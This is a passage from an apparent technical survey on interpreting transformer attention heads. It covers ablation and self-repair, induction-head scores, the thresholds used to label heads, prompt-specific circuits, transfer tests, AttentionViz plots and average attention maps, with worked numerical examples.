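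Other recent comparisons also found that attention does not always correspond to behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a language model not to use a certain word. It reports that, on the prompts where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of inserted message in a sample of 36. The message that received the most attention did not affect the model's behaviour, but one that received less did. Both studies averaged over heads, so individual heads could still have made a difference. Neither study changed the attention itself.

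In deletion tests on current models, how well attention identifies important words depends on the model and the task. *ICE* (2026) scores importance rankings by a win rate and calls a ranking "anti-faithful" if the rate is below 50%. For attention rankings on IMDb reviews, the rate was 71.3% in Llama-3.2 but 44.0% in GPT-2. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the rates were 86.4% and 64.0%, respectively.

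In the deletion tests on English text, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and ranking method were anti-faithful, most of them with gradient rankings. The gradient often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest. Jain and Wallace counted poor agreement with gradients against attention, but the disagreement may therefore sometimes come from errors in the gradient rankings. *ICE* also found almost no correlation between a ranking's faithfulness and its agreement with human judgements in the three models it compared, so a plausible map isn't more likely to be faithful.

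### When other components compensate

Ablating (removing) a head may not make "Paris" less likely even if the head's attention to "France" helped the model predict it, because a later head can compensate. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit of "Paris", the number that the final softmax turns into its probability. A later head B adds 2 only if nothing before it has already done so. Ablating A then leaves the logit unchanged because B takes over, while ablating both lowers it by 2. Head A's attention to "France" was part of how the model reached its answer in the normal run, although the model could have reached the same answer without it. In that run, B's map might show only an attention sink.

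McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation of this kind in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 prompts about facts, replacing each layer's output with its output from other prompts. They then compared the layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's preferred next token. The direct effect is what the layer itself contributes to that logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when later layers can respond to the ablation.

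In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose information they might need. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed much more than before. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

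A small model shows why ablation alone can be ambiguous. Let x be what one component writes, which equals some input u in a normal run. The output is y = x + f(x, u), where f is what later components add. If f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise, the later components make up for the loss of x. If f = −x, they erase whatever x contributes. With repair, the normal output u comes entirely from x, while with erasure the output is 0 whatever x is. Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged in both cases, so an experimenter who looks only at the effect of the ablation can't tell them apart.

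*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended this to single heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct next token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the prediction improved after the ablation.

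Part of the repair needs no other head. Before a model computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the final residual stream vector by a scale S proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output often shortens this vector, so the new scale S' is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. The logit changes by

(S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect.

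If the original logit is 10, the ratio S/S' is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale therefore restores almost 40% of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Later layers also counteract earlier ones without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In 5 of 7 model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. If a layer always removes 30% of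 what the previous layer writes, ablating a contribution of 10 changes the result by only 7.

A weak effect from ablation therefore shows that the head wasn't necessary on that input, but the model may still have used it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that when two components do the same job, removing one may have a small effect while removing both has a large one. Ablating groups of heads can reveal this redundancy. Researchers can also hold later components fixed so that they can't compensate, as Kamath and colleagues did with the attention of other heads in the "Aunt Sally" experiment.

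Ablating a head removes what it collects from every position. To test a single cell of the map, an experimenter would have to remove only position j's contribution, α_ij f(x_j). The direct effect of that contribution shows whether it raises the logit of the predicted token, and recomputing the later layers without it shows how much of that effect remains.

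## From maps on examples to a general role for a head

A label such as "previous-token head" or "induction head" is a claim about how a head attends over many inputs and usually also about what it contributes to the output. To assign a role, researchers choose a pattern, measure how strongly each head shows it on many inputs, and label the heads that score above a threshold. They then intervene on those heads to test whether the model's output depends on them.

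The first studies often covered only part of this procedure. In 2019, Clark and colleagues reported heads in BERT that linked verbs to their objects, nouns to their determiners and pronouns to the people they referred to. According to Kadem and Zheng, these clear patterns encouraged the belief that attention weights could explain a model's behaviour. Also in 2019, Voita and colleagues intervened on the heads of a translation model. They gave each head a learned gate and added a penalty for open gates, so that training selected the heads the model needed.

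### Induction heads

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described the best-known example of a head with a general role, the induction head. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter", an induction head at a later "Harry" attends to the earlier "Potter" and raises the logit for "Potter".

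This takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it and writes information about that token into the residual stream. The vector at position j then contains

x_j = c(t_j) + p(t_(j−1)) + …,

where c(t_j) represents the token at position j and p(t_(j−1)) is what the previous-token head wrote about the token before it. The query of the induction head at position i depends on the current token, t_i. Its query-key matrix gives a high score when t_(j−1) is the same token as t_i, so the head attends to the position just after the earlier occurrence. Its output-value matrix then raises the logit of t_j. A head in the first layer can't work this way, because the vector at "Potter" doesn't yet contain anything about "Harry".

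A map of one sentence about Harry Potter wouldn't establish this role. The head might attend from any first name to any surname, or to names in general. Olsson and colleagues therefore tested heads on random tokens that repeat. Suppose a block of L different random tokens appears twice in a row. For a query at position i in the second copy, the same token occurred at position i − L, and the token that followed it is at position i − L + 1. The induction score is the head's average weight on that position:

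induction score = (1/L) Σ α_(i, i−L+1), summed over the L positions of the second copy.

Grammar and facts about the world are no help in predicting random tokens. If a model predicts the second copy well, it must be using the first. The same sequences also separate induction from other patterns. With blocks of 25 tokens, a query at position 30 should put most of its weight on a different position for each role:

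| Role | Key position in general | Key position for query 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | i − L + 1 | 6 |
| Duplicate token | i − L | 5 |
| Previous token | i − 1 | 29 |
| Attention sink | 1 | 1 |

All the repeats are the same distance apart, so a head that always attended 24 positions back would also have a perfect induction score on these sequences. Using blocks of other lengths, or adding tokens between the copies, would lower that head's score but leave a true induction head's score high.

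The induction score measures only where the head attends, which is half of its role. To test the other half, researchers can check whether the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to, and whether ablating the head makes the second copy of a repeated sequence harder to predict. When Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads on ordinary text, small models lost much of the benefit of having more earlier text. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

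They also found heads that passed the random-token test but did something broader on natural text. For example, when a passage was followed by its translation, such a head could attend to the word to be translated next, even though no token had repeated. The random-token test identifies heads that can copy literally, but it may not show what else those heads do.

### Scores, thresholds and labels

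Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a variant of this test to label all 1,088 heads in five Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Each input has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should predict the target. They averaged each head's attention from the last position over many such inputs and applied these thresholds:

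| Label | Average weight on | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | The position just before | 0.20 |
| Sink | The first position | 0.30 |
| Induction | The earlier occurrence of the current word | 0.15 |

With a start token there are 22 positions, so a head that attended equally to all of them would give each a weight of about 0.045. The thresholds are well above that, but otherwise they are a matter of choice. When a head shows several patterns, each score is divided by its threshold, and the pattern with the highest result decides the label if that result is at least 1.5 times the next. Otherwise, the label depends on the entropy of the attention, which measures how widely the attention spreads.

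Suppose a head has a weight of 0.24 on the previous token and 0.27 on the first position. The divided scores are 1.2 and 0.9, which are too close to determine the label. If the remaining 0.49 is spread evenly over the other 20 positions, the entropy is about 3.6 bits and the head counts as "diffuse". If all of the 0.49 falls on one of the ten extra words, the entropy is about 1.5 bits and the head counts as a previous-token head.

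Such borderline cases affect how heads are labelled. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7% to 35% of the labels. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed but sampled new random words, 77% to 87% of heads got the same label as before. At these rates, roughly 19 to 33 heads in a 144-head model would get a different label, even though the task and the model were the same.

Two studies could also report induction heads in the same model and mean different heads, because they define the label differently. As the table shows, this "induction" label is based on attention to the earlier occurrence itself, whereas an induction head in Olsson's sense attends to the token after it. Only about 2% to 6% of the heads in each model received the label. When Bayat Makou and colleagues measured attention to the following token, 100 of the 1,088 heads passed the same threshold of 0.15.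 Replacing one definition with the other left 86.9% of the labels unchanged.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise the practice of naming heads more generally in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. Researchers choose a task, find the heads that matter for it and name them after it. This produces a growing list of separate labels that depend on the chosen tasks and don't show how heads relate to each other. Cho and colleagues propose describing heads through the singular vectors of their weight matrices instead. Adler and colleagues start from a corpus and rank heads by how far each head's attention on a text departs from its average pattern.

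### How many inputs a role needs

Suppose a head shows a pattern on n independent inputs without exception. If its true exception rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the exception rate is the p that makes this probability 5%, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Inputs without an exception | 95% upper bound on the exception rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
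| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single input therefore rules out almost nothing. A head that breaks the pattern on 95% of inputs would still show it on one input in twenty. For larger samples with no exceptions, the bound is close to 3/n, so reducing it tenfold requires ten times as many inputs. If one of 300 inputs is an exception, the bound rises from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

The formula requires independent inputs, and the rows of one map aren't independent. The researcher also has to decide beforehand what counts as an exception, because it's easy to excuse a failed case afterwards by narrowing the pattern, for instance from "attends to the verb's object" to "attends to the verb's object unless it's a pronoun".

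The bound also applies only to the distribution the inputs came from. In the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, which used random words whose meaning was irrelevant, the smallest Pythia model predicted the target correctly in 67.0% of cases when all the words were very common, but in only 30.1% when they were fairly rare. A sample of common words, however large, would have greatly underestimated how often this model fails on rare ones. The four larger models were correct in at least 92.9% of cases in every frequency range.

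Choosing a head after looking at its map also risks picking a chance match. BERT's base version and GPT-2 small both have 144 heads. If a pattern appears by chance in 5% of heads on any one sentence, about 7 of the 144 will show it. The probability that none do is 0.95^144, or about 0.06%, if the heads are independent. Someone who searches all the maps of one sentence for a head that links verbs to objects will therefore almost certainly find one. Someone who accepts any of 20 such patterns should expect about 144 chance matches.

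Testing heads on new inputs quickly removes these coincidences. If chance matches are independent between sentences, the expected number of heads that match by chance on two sentences is 144 × 0.05² = 0.36, and on three it is 0.018. The sentence used to choose a head shouldn't count as evidence for its role, but a researcher can then apply the table above to fresh inputs.

### Attending, being necessary and being useful

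Even a pattern without exceptions may not affect the output. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of a head's function: the head attends from one kind of word to another, the model's accuracy falls when this attention is absent, or its accuracy rises when this attention increases.

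They studied language models that translate from English into German, French, Polish and Russian, using sentences whose translation depends on earlier ones. For example, German has several words for "it", and the right one depends on the grammatical gender of the noun "it" refers to. The model counts as correct if it gives the right translation a higher probability than versions with a wrong word in that place.

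To test a head, they set its weight on the relevant positions to a chosen value C. If Y is the set of those positions and m is their number, each position in Y gets the score

s'_ij = log( C / (m(1 − C)) × Σ_(k not in Y) exp(s_ik) ),

and all other scores stay the same. In the earlier example with weights of 0.576, 0.140 and 0.284, giving the second position a weight of 0.99 means raising its score from 0 to 6.41. The weights on the other two positions then fall to 0.0067 and 0.0033. The intervention always takes attention away from other words, so a fall in accuracy may result from that loss. Maka and colleagues therefore find increases in accuracy easier to interpret.

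Some heads had high average attention but no measurable effect. Head 9 in layer 14 of EuroLLM 1.7B, a multilingual model, attended strongly from the translated pronoun to the position of the English pronoun. The researchers varied this attention weight from 0.01 to 0.99 and found no statistically significant change in accuracy. They suggest that other heads with the same attention pattern made this one redundant. The model doesn't depend on this head to choose the pronoun, even though the head's attention score suggests a clear role.

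Other heads were useful in several ways. Across 50 combinations of model, target language and translation problem, Maka and colleagues found "general-purpose" heads, which improved accuracy when they attended to different kinds of words. Two heads in layer 18 of EuroLLM 1.7B did this across several relations, languages and problems. On prompts like the one about Mary and John, a head in layer 20 strengthened the model's preference for the right name when it attended along any of five links between names. A label that named only one of these relations would be true but incomplete.

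Forcing an attention weight to 0.99 shows what a head could contribute, which may differ from what it does in an ordinary run. Maka and colleagues checked this by training the query and key matrices of single heads so that the heads attended more to a chosen word. For one of the layer-18 heads, training gave an improvement of 2.25 percentage points, compared with 3.00 from forcing the weight. For a head in layer 21, the improvement was only 1.00 point, compared with 3.58.

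A head can also have several attention patterns without any intervention. In 2023, Janiak and colleagues described a single head in a four-layer language model that behaved in several apparently unrelated ways, depending on the text. Small samples can miss such behaviour. If a head attends to the previous token in 90% of texts and does something else in the other 10%, a random sample of ten texts has a 35% chance of showing only the first behaviour. Averaging over a larger sample can still hide the second, because average attention to the previous token would remain high, so the researcher has to look at the exceptions separately.

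### When the dataset suggests the meaning

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described a related problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. They studied individual neurons and activation directions in BERT in the usual way, by collecting the sentences that activated each one most strongly and looking for what those sentences had in common. Within one dataset, the sentences often seemed to share a simple theme, but in another dataset the same neuron seemed to represent something else.

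This can happen even when the measurements are correct. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 for a sentence with a song title, 2 for one with a date and 4 for one with both. A collection of questions about music may contain many song titles and almost no dates, so the sentences that activate the neuron most would suggest a "song title" neuron, while those from a collection of historical articles would suggest a "date" neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of possible sentences that each dataset covers.

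Researchers often describe an attention head by looking at the inputs on which it attends most strongly, but those inputs depend on the dataset. If they suggest the wrong role for the head, more inputs from the same dataset would make the researcher more confident in that role. Testing on random tokens has a similar limitation, since a head that links a word to its translation would have nothing to attend to. A better check is to write down the proposed role, use it to predict the head's attention on a different dataset and count the wrong predictions.

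### Different circuits for one task

A head's role is often part of a circuit, a set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce most of a model's performance on a task. If a head has a general role in a task, one might expect it to work with the same components each time. Two 2026 studies tested this and at first seem to reach opposite conclusions.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, present ACC++, a method that finds a separate circuit for each prompt. It uses the sum over singular vectors of the query-key matrix and also splits the query position's vector into the embedding and the outputs of earlier components, each written o_m:

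s_ij = Σ_m Σ_k σ_k (l_k · o_m)(r_k · x_j) / √d.

Each term pairs one earlier component with one singular direction, and ACC++ treats that part of the component's output as a possible signal to the head. The method proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a head that contributes directly to the prediction and a pair of positions with a large attention weight.
2. Estimate how much each signal increases that weight, taking into account its effect on the competing positions.
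3. Remove the strongest signals one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold.
4. Do the same on the key side.
5. Repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote the removed signals.

Franco and colleagues applied this to prompts like the one about Mary and John, in 15 wordings and two name orders. The right answer is the second name, Kelly, in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", and the first name, Justin, in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". They compared circuits by the connections and singular directions the circuits had in common.

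In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each name order. In Pythia-160M, they formed more, smaller clusters, which mostly followed the wording. Bayat Makou and colleagues call these clusters "prompt families".

Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small belongs to both clusters. It attends from the final "to" to the name that should come next and copies it, so its maps look much alike for both orders, but the signals behind this attention differ. For the prompt about Kelly, four earlier heads wrote a feature at her name that an automatic labelling program described as "second item in a parallel pair". For the prompt about Justin, whose name comes first, the labels referred to parallel or repeated structure in general. The two circuits' combined query-side signals had a negative cosine similarity.

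The role "attends to the right name and copies it" therefore covers both orders, while "attends to the second name" covers only one. The labels are less certain, because a language model wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a test that compared their strongest examples with random ones. Franco and colleagues measured the difference between the signals directly, so it doesn't depend on the labels.

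They found a similar division across languages in the multilingual model mGPT. The circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts shared many components, and these circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. A head could therefore have the same role in several languages while responding to partly different signals in each.

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only the frequency of the words in their copying task. They tested five models on four frequency ranges and a mixed control condition, with three samples of words for each, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. To find each circuit, they replaced the value of one connection at a time with its value from an input without the repetition, and dropped the connection if this barely changed the output.

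The circuits differed a great deal. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured overlap as the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, the mean overlap was 0.366 between circuits from different frequency ranges and 0.385 between circuits from different samples of the same range. This gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. Someone who compared only the circuits could conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

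### How transfer tests decide

A transfer test takes what a researcher found under one condition and measures whether it works under another. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with a core of connections that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. They added the connections that appeared in only one condition, for example the one with rare words, and measured how much accuracy improved on each condition. They then calculated

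transfer efficiency = mean improvement on the other conditions / improvement on the original condition.

In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections that looked specific to one frequency range helped almost equally with all ranges. They raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, a ratio of 97.0%. The ratio should be close to 0% if the connections were specialised for rare words and close to 100% if they do general work.

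To check that their test could detect a lack of transfer, Bayat Makou and colleagues also built a case where transfer should fail. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue at the start that indicates which one applies. Under one rule, the model must copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, as an induction head does. Under the other, it must ignore the text and answer from a table it memorised in training.

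Ablation confirmed that six of the trained models used different parts for the two rules. Removing the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not memory, and removing the feed-forward parts in those layers had the opposite effect. The results for these models were very different from those for word frequency:

| Comparison | Overlap within a condition | Overlap between conditions | Transfer efficiency |
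|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81.4% |
| Word frequency, Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92.6% |
| Word frequency, Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97.0% |
| Copying and memorised table | 0.789 | 0.211 | −5.6% |

Pythia-1.4B had the lowest overlap of the Pythia models and the highest transfer efficiency, so low overlap alone is poor evidence of different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the models contain many redundant routes. Their method removes connections one by one, and small differences between inputs can determine which of several equivalent routes remains.

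The heads' roles were more stable than the connections. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three samples from the same range, but all 25 heads that attended to the target word, as induction heads should, belonged to the core shared by all conditions. Attention sinks were rare in the core of every model, even when the researchers varied the thresholds for the labels.

They also exchanged residual stream vectors between frequency ranges. For example, they took the vector at the last position from an input with rare words and put it into a run with common words. In a late layer of the four larger models, this made the model predict the rare target at least 94% of the time. The success rate for exchanges within a range differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Later layers in these models could therefore use what had been computed by that point, regardless of the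 frequency range it came from.

A transfer test that treats heads as whole units can make an incomplete circuit look sufficient. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections that their method had selected. Keeping everything that a selected component sends to later ones, which is more common, raised the measured accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model, because it restored many connections outside the circuit.

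The evidence for a single mechanism also has gaps. The added connections helped slightly more with their own frequency range, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the missing activations with zeros, but the larger models also lost most of their accuracy, which makes a small difference hard to detect. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, only Pythia-410M, of the five models, showed a reliable advantage for a circuit's own frequency range, of 1.9 points.

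The method also keeps or removes each connection for the whole text at once, without distinguishing which features pass along it. Two conditions could use the same connection at different positions or for different features, and their circuits would look identical. Franco and colleagues found differences at this level, so the two studies are compatible. Components can differ while the computation stays the same, and a head can keep its role while attending for different reasons.

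Franco and colleagues didn't run a transfer test of this kind. One could take the signals that head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small receives in the prompt about Jack and Kelly, insert them into the prompt about Justin and Daniel, and check which name the head attends to. A signal for the second item in a pair should make the head attend to "Daniel", the wrong answer. If it does, the two name orders depend on different mechanisms, and the difference affects the output. There is less reason to expect transfer to fail between the wording clusters in Pythia-160M, because that model's circuits for rare and common words also looked different, yet most of what they added transferred.

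## Pooling many inputs: joint query-key plots and average attention

An induction score measures one pattern that the researcher chose beforehand, while plotting the queries and keys of many inputs together can reveal patterns the researcher wasn't looking for. Averaging a head's attention over many inputs gives a baseline for judging what is unusual about a single map.

### Plotting queries and keys together

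Yeh and colleagues designed AttentionViz because earlier tools displayed the attention of only one sentence or image at a time. It draws a scatterplot for each head in four steps:

1. Run the model on a sample of inputs and collect the head's queries and keys. For BERT and GPT-2 small, 200 random sentences gave about 10,000 points per head, counting both queries and keys.
2. Shift all the keys by the same vector, so that the average key coincides with the average query.
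3. Multiply all the queries by a number c and all the keys by 1/c. Choose the c for which the distance between a query and a key best tracks their dot product, giving more weight to pairs that are close together.
4. Project the vectors, which have 64 entries, onto two or three dimensions.

The shift and the scaling leave every attention map unchanged, as the section on the query and key matrices explains. In GPT-2, the average query's length is 4.59 less than the average key's, while in BERT the two differ by only 0.41. Without scaling, the queries of some GPT-2 heads would form a tiny cluster inside a loose cloud of keys.

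Distance can approximate attention because vectors that point in similar directions tend to have large dot products. AttentionViz uses cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. In the three-key example, the query (2, 0) is at distances of 0, 1 and 0.293 from the keys, which have attention weights of 0.576, 0.140 and 0.284. The closer keys get more attention. However, a long key can get more attention than a closer one. A fourth key of (4, 4) would also be at a distance of 0.293, but its dot product with the query is 8, so it would get about 98% of the attention.

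Such exceptions were fairly limited in practice. Yeh and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between distance and dot product in each head, where −1 would mean that a larger dot product always goes with a smaller distance. The mean was −0.938 for BERT, −0.792 for GPT-2, and −0.873 and −0.884 for two vision transformers. The plots are therefore a less reliable guide to GPT-2 than to the other models.

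Two points can also be close together in the plot without representing any attention. A sample of 5,000 queries and 5,000 keys has 25 million pairs, but only about 125,000 of them (0.5%) come from the same sentence, and the rest don't appear in any attention map. Even within a sentence, a query may give little weight to a nearby key if other keys match it better. And a change of basis in the queries and keys could move the points without changing any map. A shape in the plot is therefore a reason to look at the maps, which Yeh and colleagues did before interpreting the shapes they found.

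### Spirals, clumps and colours

Several heads in layer 3 of BERT formed spirals. Colouring the points by their position in the sentence showed that later tokens were closer to the centre, and maps of individual sentences confirmed that one such head attends to the next token. Other heads formed many small clumps, which were also positional and often had an even tighter pattern. In "look at self" heads, queries and keys overlapped because tokens attended to themselves and to other occurrences of the same word.

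Searching for a word helped to tell these heads apart, because its occurrences were scattered over the plot in positional heads but gathered in one or a few clusters in heads that respond to meaning. Three experts who tried the tool wondered how much of the structure came purely from position. One suggested test was to change or remove the position vectors that the model adds to its embeddings and see whether the spirals disappear.

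Yeh and colleagues looked for heads that respond to colour by giving a vision transformer artificial images with gradients of colour or brightness. One head arranged the grey patches by brightness and another arranged the coloured patches by hue, wherever the patches were in the image. In the attention maps, patches also attended most to others of the same brightness or colour. Another head sorted striped patterns by the spacing and angle of the stripes. These images contain little besides colour, brightness or stripes, so the results show that the heads can match patches by these properties, but not how much the properties matter in photographs. One expert proposed comparing the same striped patch in a picture of a zebra and a picture of an umbrella.

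In a plot of one head in the vision transformer's first layer, each patch's query and key formed a tight pair, far from all the others, and the patch attended only to itself. Yeh and colleagues then compared the head's learned query and key matrices and found a correlation of 0.94. Matrices this similar give each patch a query and a key that point in almost the same direction, which favours the patch attending to itself on any image.

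The shapes for BERT were mostly the same across datasets. The exception was a set of sentence pairs used to test whether one sentence follows from the other, where some heads in later layers produced layered bands of queries and keys. In one of these heads, the start, middle and end of the text received the most attention, and most tokens attended within their own sentence. This head may be able to detect the boundary between the two sentences. Pooling more ordinary text would probably not have revealed this behaviour.

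The final projection step introduces its own errors. AttentionViz offers principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the points vary most, as well as t-SNE and UMAP, which are designed to keep close neighbours together but can distort larger distances. One expert liked the spirals but asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Yeh and colleagues responded that visual findings need to be tied to interventions. The plots also leave out the value vectors, so they don't show what information a head moves.

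### Fixed attention during and after training

If a head attended in the same way on every input, one average map would describe it completely. Researchers have tested how much models need attention that varies with the input by training models with fixed attention from the start and by replacing the attention of already trained models.

Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, took the first approach. They gave seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer a fixed pattern. (The encoder is the part of a translation model that reads the original sentence.) One head always attended to the previous token, for example, and another spread its attention over the earlier text, with more on nearer tokens. Only the eighth head computed its weights from the input. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures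 overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Heads in each encoder layer | English to German | German to English | Vietnamese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 learned | 25.02 | 30.99 | 26.15 |
| 7 fixed and 1 learned | 24.63 | 30.61 | 29.16 |
| 1 learned | 23.87 | 30.17 | 25.03 |

The small losses for German were not statistically significant. For Vietnamese, where there was much less training data, the fixed patterns improved the score by 3 points, perhaps because the model didn't have to learn them. When Raganato and colleagues switched off single heads in the trained German models, removing the fixed previous-token head lowered the score by more than 3 points, compared with less than 1 for the learned head. The decoder, which produces the translation, still had ordinary attention.

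Adler and colleagues cite a more radical example, *Synthesizer* (2021), in which Tay and colleagues found that models with synthetic and even random attention matrices were competitive with ordinary ones.

A model can therefore learn to do well with attention that hardly depends on the input. When attention is fixed during training, the values and feed-forward layers develop around the fixed patterns. An ordinary model may still use the differences between its maps, because these parts developed around attention that varies.

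Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced the attention in ordinary trained models. For each head, they averaged the attention maps over many texts, entry by entry, and used this average map for every input. They froze the rest of the model and trained a new classifier on its vectors. In six models of the BERT type, replacing all the maps reduced performance by an average of 8%. Replacing half of them usually made little or no difference.

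To choose that half, they let each head use a mixture λA + (1 − λ)C, where A is its actual map and C is its average map. They learned a λ for each head together with a classifier, then replaced the heads with the smallest λ.

The average of 8% hides large differences between tasks, as the results for RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, show:

| Task | Ordinary attention | Average maps | All weights set to zero |
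|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Recognising names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The last column matters because a model can do well on some tasks without moving any information between tokens. For recognising names, attention raises the score from 0.57 to 0.92, and average maps preserve 91% of this gain. For deciding whether one sentence follows from another, attention raises the score from 0.66 to 0.78, but average maps preserve only 25% of the gain. This task depends on comparing particular words in the two sentences, and a fixed map can't adjust to where those words are.

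Average maps worked as well as they did partly because many heads follow simple patterns. In about 90% of RoBERTa's average maps, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours. Hassid and colleagues also found that the replacement reduced performance more in better models, and more on predicting masked words than on the other tasks. They attribute the larger drop on masked words to the models' specialisation in the task they were trained on. The new classifier may have made up for some of the lost performance, so the results show how much information remained in the vectors, but not whether the original model would have given the same outputs.

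### Average attention by token type

An average map by position contains, for example, the average weight from the seventh token to the fifth, whatever the words are. Adler and colleagues average by word instead. They call each entry in a model's vocabulary a token type, so two occurrences of "river" are different tokens of the same type. For a query of type s and a key of type t, the corpus mean field is

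P_st = the average, over all positions i of type s, of Σ α_ij over the positions j of type t.

If type t is absent from a text, it counts as receiving zero attention. Suppose "river" occurs once before 2% of the occurrences of "bank", and in those cases a head attends from "bank" to "river" with an average weight of 0.3. The entry for "bank" and "river" is then 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. A small entry can therefore mean that the head gives the word little attention or that the two words rarely occur together.

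The mean field also gives an estimate of what the head writes on average at tokens of type s:

ẑ_s = Σ_t P_st f(c_t),

where c_t is the average residual stream vector of type t at that layer. The estimate would be exact if the attention that a word receives were uncorrelated with the value it carries, and if transforming an average vector gave the same result as averaging the transformed vectors. Layer normalisation makes the second condition only approximately true.

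Adler and colleagues tested the estimate by predicting how the average vectors of the 1,000 most common token types change through a model. They started with the embeddings, added ẑ_s for every head in a layer, applied the layer's feed-forward part once to the result, and repeated this for each layer. Apart from measuring the mean fields beforehand, this rollout involves no text. (Unlike attention rollout, it includes the values and feed-forward parts.) They then compared the predictions with the true average vectors from texts the model had processed. The table gives the mean cosine similarity over all layers, after subtracting the overall average from each set of vectors:

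| Prediction from | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus mean field | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Each token type run on its own | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |
| The same average attention for all query types | 0.786 | 0.682 | 0.430 |

The mean field was the best predictor in all three models. Replacing it with counts of how often words occur near each other gave 0.834 for GPT-2 and 0.724 for Gemma, so much of average attention reflects which words tend to occur together. The rollout was less accurate for two Llama models. The estimates of their heads' outputs were about as good as for the other models, and most of the error came from applying the feed-forward part to an average vector.

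The results also depend on the corpus. When Adler and colleagues measured GPT-2's mean field on books from before 1919 and used it to predict average vectors on web text, the similarity fell from 0.910 to 0.826. Running each type on its own gave 0.799, so the change of corpus removed about three quarters of the improvement over that baseline. Moving between two collections of web text made almost no difference.

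### Splitting one weight into two parts

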